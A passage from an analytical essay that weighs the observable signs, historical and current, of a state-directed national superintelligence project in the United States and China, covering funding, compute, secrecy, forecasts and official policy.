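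An observer can learn more from who has authority over training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that, if the US government ran such a project, a board of technical experts should have legal power from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. Foreign analysts could read about that board in the law that created it. But a safety regulator might have nearly the same power, just as a drug regulator can halt a clinical trial without running the drug company. A regulator can usually only refuse, so an order to begin a training run the company had not planned is better evidence that the state is directing the work.

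A government that directs a project will also want the finished model. Outsiders might notice that a company had trained a model and never offered it to customers, or had delivered one to a classified network. Either would be weak evidence of state control, because companies already hold some models back for their own reasons and make special versions for military customers. It would be more suspicious if paying customers suddenly lost access to a model and no safety problem or high running cost explained it.

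The main compulsory power in the United States is the Defense Production Act. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government may be able to use it to force AI companies to accept defence contracts, and to control who gets scarce materials and facilities. The government could then take most of the computing power for its own project, which would stop everyone else's frontier training without nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that such a use is legally contested. It would certainly be easy to notice, but milder uses are routine. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings under the act to most of its orders, and the government used the same powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A company may also sign a contract because it expects to be forced if it refuses, in which case there is no order to find.

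Job advertisements can show that a company employs people with security clearances, and so can the secure rooms it must build before its staff can handle classified material. These are weak evidence of a national project because any firm that sells cloud computing to an intelligence agency has both. A rule that everyone who trains the main model needs a clearance would be much stronger evidence. It would probably exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend, and some of them would complain publicly or join competitors, which could reveal the rule to outsiders. Still, a company worried about spies might restrict the same people without any instruction from the state.

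The most dramatic sign would be researchers moving to a government site, as physicists moved to Los Alamos in 1943. Colleagues and journalists would soon notice if several hundred well-known engineers left San Francisco in the same month. A dozen engineers on loan to a national laboratory would be much weaker evidence, because companies and public laboratories exchange staff for ordinary joint research. But the government may not need to move anyone, since researchers can use a distant data centre from a guarded office in their own city.

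### Scoring three programmes

A simple way to compare programmes is to score each part 0 if absent, 1 if partial and 2 if more or less complete. The table does this for three American cases: the Manhattan Project; the F-22, a fighter jet that Lockheed Martin developed under an ordinary defence contract; and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The scores are rough judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them by a point.

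| Part of state direction | Manhattan Project | F-22 contract | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of funding | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ownership | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Power to start and stop the work | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exclusive access to the result | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compulsory powers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security clearances | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Staff moved to government sites | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **10** | **4** |

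Even the Manhattan Project relied on contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But the army owned the sites, forced landowners to sell, and decided what the contractors would make.

The F-22 fighter contract scores much higher than the emergency vaccine programme, although nobody would call it a national mobilisation. The government paid for the aircraft's development and was the only buyer, because Congress had banned exports. In 2009 the government decided to stop at 187 aircraft. The engineers remained Lockheed Martin employees throughout.

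Under Warp Speed, the government paid for most of Moderna's development work. Pfizer took no American public money for development, but sold 100 million doses in advance for $1.95 billion. Pfizer could have continued if the government had pulled out, and both companies kept ownership of their vaccines and sold them abroad. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion article by the economist Sebastien Laye, proposes a similar partnership to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The government would set the goals, coordinate computing power and provide security. Such a programme could have much the same aim as a new Manhattan Project and still score only 4 or 5.

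The totals only rank programmes. A programme that scores 10 does not have two and a half times as much state direction as one that scores 4, and the seven parts are not equally important. Suppose a company got all its revenue from public contracts, and all its researchers had clearances and worked on an army base. It would score 6, more than Warp Speed, even if it alone decided what to train and whom to sell it to. The 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" is hard to score because the commissioners specified contracts and priority ratings, but not who could start or stop a training run. The result might have resembled either Warp Speed or the real Manhattan Project.

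Anderson-Samways and Delaney avoid the problem of weights by using only two criteria and requiring both. They count a project as government-led if the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model to use as it chooses. Officials do not have to make daily technical decisions, and the company may keep a copy. The Manhattan Project and the F-22 meet both criteria, with a bomb or an aircraft in place of the model. Operation Warp Speed does not, at least for Pfizer's vaccine.

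Two of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's hypothetical cases fall just short of being government-led projects. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model as it likes. In the other, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses. They say a combination of the two could qualify. A country could therefore end up with a government-led project by passing two fairly modest laws several years apart, without anyone announcing a project.

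### What eleven forecasters expected

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used this definition to estimate how likely a US government project is. They found 82 possible participants through publications, think tanks, former government posts and their own contacts. They scored them on knowledge of the US government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record, and invited 26. Eleven attended a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies.

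The milestone was a system called AIR-10, which would make leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. The speedup excludes gains in hardware and in the engineering of large training runs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which team was which would then compare the results.

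Participants had to imagine that someone in the United States builds the world's first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimate the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. Their average answer was 34%, divided as follows:

| Form of project | Probability | Where the work would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, public or private |
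| Private contractor | 9% | One private laboratory |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory |
| Nationalisation | 4% | Begins in a private laboratory, ends in a government one |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | One private laboratory |

About a third of the points, 12 out of 34, went to forms in which a single private laboratory does all the work. A consortium could also leave researchers where they already work, so an observer would learn little from seeing none of them move to government sites. Tracking money might not reveal a consortium, the most likely form, either, since one participant pointed out that it may need only coordination.

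The participants put the probability of military or intelligence control at 46% if a government-led project succeeded. Four of them thought a security agency would probably run the project because national security would be the main reason for having one. Others mentioned the Department of Energy's experience with large computers and the possibility that military control would exclude foreign researchers. Multiplying the 46% by the 34% probability that a government-led project reaches AIR-10 first gives a probability of about 16% that a project under military or intelligence control does so.

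The 90% interval around the 34% is very wide, from 11% to 61%. It averages participants' ranges for the answer an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information. Discussion did little to narrow the interval. The organisers showed participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. Among these, the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the notable AI models. A simple model that weighted all five categories equally gave 59%. Most participants raised their estimates a little, but their first answers still predicted their last ones closely. The policy experts ended at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. A rough public forecast on Metaculus, for a differently defined milestone, stood at 13%.

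Eleven people, some of them from the organisers' own networks, can't settle the matter. The 34% also leaves out any government project that a company beats to AIR-10, and any that starts afterwards and aims higher, so it is not the probability that the United States will ever run a national superintelligence project. Three participants thought it more likely that the government would acquire a system after a company had built it. Laye's article says the workshop confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but the participants gave a government-led project about one chance in three. They thought its most likely form was a consortium, the category in which Anderson-Samways and Delaney place the Manhattan Project.

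### The missing fission papers

Even if outsiders can't see who is in charge of a project, an effort to hide the work might reveal it. The best-known example involves Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by anything. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, he joined the air force but kept reading about uranium when he could. The biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were building an atomic bomb.

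Flyorov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov; to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science; and to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. The lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery may also have helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, as saying that it did.

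The letters' effect is uncertain. The Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly started a bomb programme in response, but the museum says it is unclear whether he ever saw the letter. Kaftanov later recalled the letters as an essential factor. Yet Moscow had better evidence from spies. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian explains that a British report showing a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Moscow did not act on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. On 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin ordered a modest research project.

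Flyorov was right about the Americans, but the same sign would have misled him or others about other countries. According to the Linda Hall Library, he saw that German papers had stopped too and inferred that Germany was also building a bomb. Germany had a project, but Holloway puts it at about 1,000 people and says the government essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. The German invasion nearly stopped Soviet fission research in June 1941, and important papers by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton remained unpublished. An American reasoning as Flyorov did could have inferred from that silence that the Soviets had a bomb project, more than a year before they did.

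American physicists also began withholding fission papers in 1940, two years before the army took charge of building the bomb. They did so on their own initiative, because they feared helping Germany. Their silence was therefore good evidence that they thought fission was dangerous, but weaker evidence that the state was directing them.

After the war, American observers in turn had to judge a secret Soviet project. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that in the late 1940s the United States had very little information about the project's progress, and that estimates of when it would succeed varied widely. The Americans learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from a detection system they had only just finished. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, including miners and builders. A project of that size can evidently keep its progress secret even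 if everybody assumes it exists.

### Silence at AI companies

For AI, the obvious equivalent of Flyorov's evidence is a laboratory that stops publishing its methods. Withholding methods was already common by 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. In 2026, a search for laboratories that keep their best methods secret would turn up most of the leading American companies.

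Silence is now more likely without a state project than it was in 1942, which makes it a weaker indicator. Some invented figures show how much this matters. If a bomb project had a 90% chance of silencing the fission journals, and they had a 10% chance of going silent anyway, then silence was nine times as likely with a project as without one. If a state project today would stop a company publishing its methods 95% of the time, and companies without one keep them secret 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.06. An observer could then infer almost nothing from silence, even though it is just as common among secret projects as it was in 1942.

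Another possible sign is that leading researchers disappear from public view. An analyst could list a few hundred leading AI researchers and record who stops giving talks, publishing and posting online. The Soviet project hid people in this way. Holloway believes that Khariton's role as head of the bomb laboratory was unknown until the 1980s. But AI researchers also go quiet when they join a start-up that hasn't announced its product, or sign a strict confidentiality agreement. Disappearances are most informative when many happen together. If 40 people from four competing companies went silent in the same month and none of them turned up at a new firm, it would be hard to find a commercial explanation.

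There may be fewer people to track in future. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post from about 2025, describes how a company could hide a period of extremely fast AI progress by having a very small team of scientists direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its other staff to harmless projects, so that outsiders wouldn't notice a wave of departures, and use AI to watch for leaks. The post is speculative, and its author considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but it seems right that a secret project would have to hide fewer researchers as AI does more of the research.

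A third sign would be a growing gap between the models that a company uses internally and those it sells. In principle one could measure it in months:

gap = date of public release − date of first internal use

Outsiders usually learn the second date only after the release, if at all, so they can't measure the gap for a model that is still secret. The blog post mentions an indirect method, which is to compare a company's computing power with what its public products seem to need. A large surplus might mean that the company was using an unreleased model heavily. But the estimate requires knowing how efficient the public models are, and a company could serve its customers with models that need little computing power and use the rest for research.

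Even if someone could measure the gap, it would be ambiguous. When the blog post appeared, its author thought that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but gave several reasons why this might change. Some are the commercial reasons that AI researchers gave Field and colleagues. Companies might also hide their progress from their own government because they fear it would stop or nationalise them. In that case, a large gap would be a sign that the state was not in control.

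Safety gives companies another reason to restrict access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold. A foreign government would see an American company withholding an ability with obvious military value. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good commercial reasons to avoid causing a disaster.

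Silence about results is perhaps better evidence of a national project than silence about methods. A company that keeps its methods secret normally still wants to publicize what its models can do, because publicity attracts customers, employees and investors. A well-funded laboratory that stopped announcing achievements, hiring openly and looking for investors would be unusual for a business, though it might have a rich owner willing to wait for returns.

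### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Ordinary caution can closely resemble state secrecy. On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and increased security around their most capable models. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

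*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House shared the companies' statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Someone checking for signs of secrecy could count several: unpublished methods, powerful unreleased models, tighter security and an intelligence chief who speaks of the companies as partners.

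The episode scores close to zero, however, on the seven parts of state direction. Nothing in the statements suggests that the government paid for the research, ordered the tests, took possession of the models or could stop their training. Telling the government first also has an ordinary explanation. Security researchers normally warn whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and American agencies set many of the cryptographic standards that others use.

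Anthropic's other publications support the innocent reading. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) published improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, according to Caputo and colleagues, the company announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Five days later, it withheld the details of weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on today. The most likely reason for the difference is that the withheld details were more dangerous, since the company and its relationship with the state were presumably much the same throughout the week.

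Partial disclosure still caused alarm. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be accelerated immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies, but the same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply, and rumours spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. If American experts struggled to judge the threat from what had been disclosed, a rival's intelligence service would probably have done no better, and might have assumed something worse.

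The public announcement is some evidence against a secret state project, because a government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep them secret. But it does not rule out state direction. A company might describe the process as close consultation whether it had freely agreed with officials on what to publish or was under orders. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know whether the company could have published its methods over the government's objection.

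## What do the signs show about the United States and China today?

By December 2026, the United States and China each showed several of the signs, but no single programme in either country combined them. American companies had enormous data centres and had declared their ambition to build superintelligence, while the US government's own AI programme was fairly small and aimed at scientific discovery. The Chinese state was involved in almost every part of the country's AI industry, but outsiders could see much less of what Chinese laboratories were doing.

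### What the Genesis Mission can afford

A suspicious foreign analyst could read the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that created the programme, as evidence of a national superintelligence project. In it, Trump compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, describes a race for dominance in AI, and instructs the energy secretary to build a secure computing platform capable of "large-scale model training". AI agents on the platform are supposed to automate research, and outside users have to pass strict vetting.

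Other parts of the order point towards ordinary science policy. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. AI research itself was not among the priority fields, though better chips would help it. The platform's models are supposed to be "domain-specific", each covering one area of science. The secretary's annual report to the president must cover publications and student participation. Most of the work also depends on funding from Congress.

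Congress has offered much less than the White House wanted. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. Besides the $5 billion from federal agencies, companies have pledged $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. Even if all $7.5 billion went to computers, it would pay for only about a quarter of the Abilene data centre.

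In practice, much of the public money goes to research grants. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to twelve larger "Phase II" projects, an average of about $13 million each. The announcement brought the first year's total to 297 projects. Dividing money among that many teams is a poor match for a race to build one system.

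The department's computers are more impressive than its grants. In October 2025 Nvidia announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of its newer Blackwell processors, for the department's Argonne National Laboratory. Counting each processor as 2.5 H100s, Solstice would have the capacity of about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of Abilene's. A state could do serious AI research with that, so an observer should watch what runs on it. But it would be a strange choice for a national superintelligence project when several American companies have sites three or four times as large.

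The programme's director, Darío Gil, has also spent months publicly asking Congress for money, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project avoided doing. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, they show that the programme matters to its sponsors, but they don't suggest a frontier project, because the department's entire science budget, about $8 billion a year, would buy only about a quarter of Abilene.

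The other signs of frontier work, from the largest sites to AI-assisted research, are at the companies. The government uses Manhattan Project language, but the computing power belongs to the companies, so an observer who combined the two would mistake them for a national superintelligence project.

### What Washington can see and stop

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a process for AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for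 up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says that the order inserts the government directly into frontier AI development. This describes what officials can see better than what they can control. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would require a licence to develop or release a model. Under the order, officials can't require a training run or stop one, and they don't keep the model. The arrangement therefore meets neither of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's criteria for a government-led project.

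A government that feared only cyberattacks could reasonably issue the same order, so the order is weak evidence of a national project. The secrecy is a bigger problem for foreign observers, because a Chinese analyst can't tell whether the classified tests still cover only cyber abilities or whether the NSA now also tests how well models automate AI research. A later order that made access compulsory or let agencies use the models for their own purposes would be easier to notice and much more significant.

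The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the government even less control. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

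The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired their auditors on time. That would show whether the companies keep voluntary promises to the president, but it would not show that he directs their research.

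The Accord could still become a step towards state control. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. If Congress made the audits compulsory, required companies to hand over militarily useful models and gave officials the power to halt training, the result would resemble the combination that Anderson-Samways and Delaney thought might qualify as government-led. As of early December 2026, the audits and model handovers were voluntary or temporary, and officials had no power to halt training. The government has a stake in Intel, a chipmaker, but none of these measures gives it shares in a frontier developer.

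### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On the same day as the Accord, Trump signed the order that renamed AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name* gives the order's title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The reason Giella quotes for the change is that Trump likes the word: "It's not artificial, it's super."

Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that American agencies have no deadline for switching to the new term and don't have to change documents they have already issued. Anyone reading these documents for clues will therefore find both terms for years, with "AI" in old documents and in new ones from agencies that haven't switched, and "Super Intelligence" in other new ones. In early December, Giella found that some agencies still used the old term.

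The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) clearly shows the effect. The department describes the October grants as advancing "the frontiers of Super Intelligence (SI) for science". It would presumably have called the same work AI for science a month earlier.

The new wording can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. If the government did start a superintelligence project, it could name the project accurately, and a budget line for "Super Intelligence research" would still look like any other AI spending. Analysts can partly compensate by giving more weight to documents from before 29 September 2026, because officials who wrote "superintelligence" then probably meant more than AI in general. In later documents, analysts have to look for a description of the goal, such as AI that outperforms people at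 nearly everything or that develops its own successors.

### Computing power in China

China has far less computing power than the United States, which makes computing power a more informative sign there. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing and China 15%, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. If those shares still held at the start of 2026, when the world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, China had a little over 2 million and the United States about 11 million.

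A site with a million H100-equivalents, the scale at which OpenAI and Anthropic operate, would use 9% of American computing capacity but more than 40% of China's. An American project could rent that much without most of the industry noticing, but a Chinese project would have to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose customers would soon complain about slower service.

Nothing public suggests that China has concentrated its computing in a single national project. The best candidate for a state effort to do so is a cluster in the city of Wuhu, where 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centres. The reported investment of $37 billion exceeds the cost of the American project in Abilene, Texas, but OODA Loop notes that the Wuhu cluster will be smaller, so the money presumably covers a lot besides AI chips. The cluster is part of a plan to bring China's scattered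 data centres under closer central oversight, with the stated aim of meeting consumer demand. That oversight could later help the state reserve capacity for a single project, but for now several companies own the buildings.

Chinese developers have learned to work within these limits. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's AI conference in Shanghai, describes the scarcity of computing as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Part of the burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese-made chips. A government that put superintelligence above everything else might be expected to end the scarcity for at least one favoured laboratory, so an analyst could look for a laboratory that had stopped complaining of a shortage.

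Little is known about how Chinese developers divide their computing between customers and research. Epoch AI's method for estimating that split covers five American companies, and Chinese firms have published nothing like Anthropic's figures on how much AI research its models lead. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download, but not any models the companies keep for themselves. The available evidence therefore mostly leaves open whether China shows signs of a national superintelligence project in its use of computing or in automated AI research.

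### Who directs Chinese developers

The signs of state control are much stronger in China. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, of support for AI over five years, and that March state-led funds invested in the AI company Zhipu. Chinese developers also need government approval before offering a chatbot to the public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, notes that Baidu waited months for permission to release its ERNIE bot after demonstrating it in March 2023. American developers face no such requirement, and Executive Order 14409 expressly avoids creating one.

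The two countries also differ in their restrictions on staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These reports, now nearly two years old, suggest that Beijing considers the researchers' knowledge valuable. But a state would also restrict travel if it feared that foreign companies would recruit its best engineers, or that American officials would detain or question them.

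State involvement is weaker evidence of a national superintelligence project in China than in the United States. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous". If the Chinese government funds, licenses and supervises most major companies anyway, it would do the same with AI companies whether or not it had a superintelligence project. But if the US government bought a fifth of OpenAI and took its researchers' passports, that would be unusual enough to be a good reason to suspect a national project. An observer who scored both countries on the same scale of state direction would have to compare each score with what is normal in that country.

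Most known forms of government control are also not the kind that would indicate a national project. A licence can slow a developer down by letting the government delay a release. There is no public evidence that officials have ordered a Chinese company to train a particular frontier model or taken exclusive possession of one. The Bank of China's money is spread across chips, robots, new materials, manufacturing with living cells and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. At $28 billion a year, it is less than an eighth of Berg and Ho's $244 billion for an American project.

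Secrecy in China is similarly hard to interpret. DeepSeek published its methods when it released R1, and Chinese scientists still publish a great deal about general AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes from their papers that the work is spread over a broad base of researchers, concentrated most heavily around Beijing. By Flyorov's reasoning, this continued publication is mild evidence against a project that has absorbed the field's researchers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller secret project whose members alone have stopped publishing.

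### Does Beijing want AGI?

Analysts disagree most about the aim. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, Johnson argues that AGI is already a top priority of the Communist Party's technology planners. The argument follows official documents from 2017 onwards:

- The national AI plan of 2017 included research on "general" AI among its goals.
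- In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to seek disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier of AI.
- From 2020, Beijing and several provinces set up AGI institutes, competitions and subsidies.
- In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi held another Politburo session on AI and urged the country to seize the advantage.
- In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

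Johnson points out that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI need not compete. Factories and hospitals that use AI bring in money and political backing, which can support more ambitious research. Outsiders who read "AI+" as proof that Beijing cares only about practical applications may therefore be wrong to assume it must choose between the two.

The evidence that the practical plans are also AGI plans is weaker. None of the phrases Johnson quotes from the 2018 speech, the April 2025 session or the "AI+" plan contains the Chinese term for AGI. Johnson describes parts of the "AI+" plan as "AGI-adjacent" and argues that the 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions without naming them. Johnson may be right, but an analyst could infer the same ambition from almost any government's call for leadership in AI.

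ChinaTalk presented the sceptical case in early 2025 as a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", who disagree partly over translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean human-level AGI or simply "general-purpose AI". The Believer takes the Politburo's first use of the term, in spring 2023, as an endorsement of AGI. The Skeptic points to an article published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task, in contrast to AI built for one.

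Hannas and colleagues read hundreds of Chinese documents that use the term, and they also take it to mean a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability or exceed it. Official wording is therefore a poor guide to the aims of both the Chinese and US governments.

The Skeptic's strongest evidence is the small scale of China's state AI projects. An AI "megaproject" announced after 2017 had about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry listed AGI as a funding priority, it also listed the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described called for data centres with only 1,024 AI processors. An agency ordered to win a race to AGI would be very unlikely to ask for so little.

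Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal in early 2025, and by September he had changed that goal to artificial superintelligence. Johnson treats Wu's later statement, together with DeepSeek's R1 model, as evidence of how the Party-state sees general AI. But few people would infer the White House's intentions from a speech by Sam Altman, and such an inference is only somewhat stronger in China, where companies have more reason to match their public statements to official policy.

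ChinaTalk's editors judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, because they saw no central push and no moonshot project. They said they would change their minds if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone". The April 2025 session and the "AI+" plan came after the dialogue, so the tone may have changed. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan are mixed evidence of a change. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as chips and basic software, but treat AI mostly as something to apply across science, industry and public services. Resources have become somewhat more coordinated, as at Wuhu, but not radically centralised.

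The two positions are largely compatible. Beijing can want AGI, fund research on several routes to it and encourage companies to develop it without running a project to build it. None of the Chinese documents that either side quotes sets superintelligence as the aim. Articles such as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the Chinese military's newspaper, show that people around the armed forces are thinking about AGI, but American officers and think tanks publish on the subject too.

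### A state institute with AGI as its mission

One Chinese organisation, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), comes close to meeting both conditions on paper. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* says it is the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission. Its premises have room for 1,000 staff. According to CSET, its core is about 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities, some of them under US government programmes.

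The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, who previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, has told senior state bodies that the project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and put its first satellite into orbit in 1970. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the American comparisons with the Manhattan Project, and it deserves similar caution, because the director of a state-funded institute has an incentive to tell the state that the work is of historic importance. The comparison would be much stronger evidence if Xi had made it and committed a budget to match.

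BIGAI has chosen what Zhu calls a "small data, big task" approach over building enormous language models. Its researchers draw on neuroscience and the study of human cognition to build systems that learn from far less data. If they succeed, the institute might reach AGI without a huge data centre, and most of the physical indicators would fail. This seems fairly unlikely, because the Chinese models that have come closest to the American frontier so far have been large language models from companies such as DeepSeek. An observer can easily watch for it, though, by reading what the institute publishes.

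Research similar to BIGAI's has since spread to other places. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, published after DeepSeek's success, reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in real surroundings. Their test bed is Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a group led from Peking University are working. In April 2025 Shanghai's government also listed embodied and brain-inspired AI as branches of its own AGI programme. The state is funding several approaches in several cities, as governments normally do when nobody knows what will work. This doesn't rule out a crash programme, since the Manhattan Project also pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once. But the Manhattan Project had one commander, and no public source identifies anyone in that role for AGI in China.

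### The data centre that nobody can see

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a secret project might be housed in a guarded complex of roughly 1,500 acres under construction south-west of Beijing. Most analysts think the complex is a military headquarters. The usual view, given in Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*, is that it will replace the armed forces' older command centre in the Western Hills.

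Webster accepts that the site is probably a command centre but thinks it could also hold a data centre. The site is ten times the size of the Pentagon and shows signs of underground construction, which satellites can't see into. Tight security would look normal at a command centre. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. Webster adds that a single large campus suits AI training better than scattered sites, because chips lose time when they exchange data over long distances.

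Some of this is less suggestive than it sounds. Webster compares the complex with a 92-acre campus that Meta is planning in Louisiana, but 92 acres is about 4 million square feet, the floor area Meta announced for the buildings. The land around them is larger than the Beijing site. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW network also suggests that a project could spread its training over distant sites.

The main difficulty is the lack of anything to observe. Webster says plainly that there is "no public evidence" of large AI computing facilities at the site, on the basis of a preliminary, non-specialist review. He then adds that the Party would try to conceal the evidence if it had a covert programme. That is surely true, but it means that the absence of evidence can't count against the idea. If *S* is a satellite picture of a guarded building site with no visible cooling towers, then with successful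 concealment

P(S | hidden data centre) ≈ P(S | command centre only),

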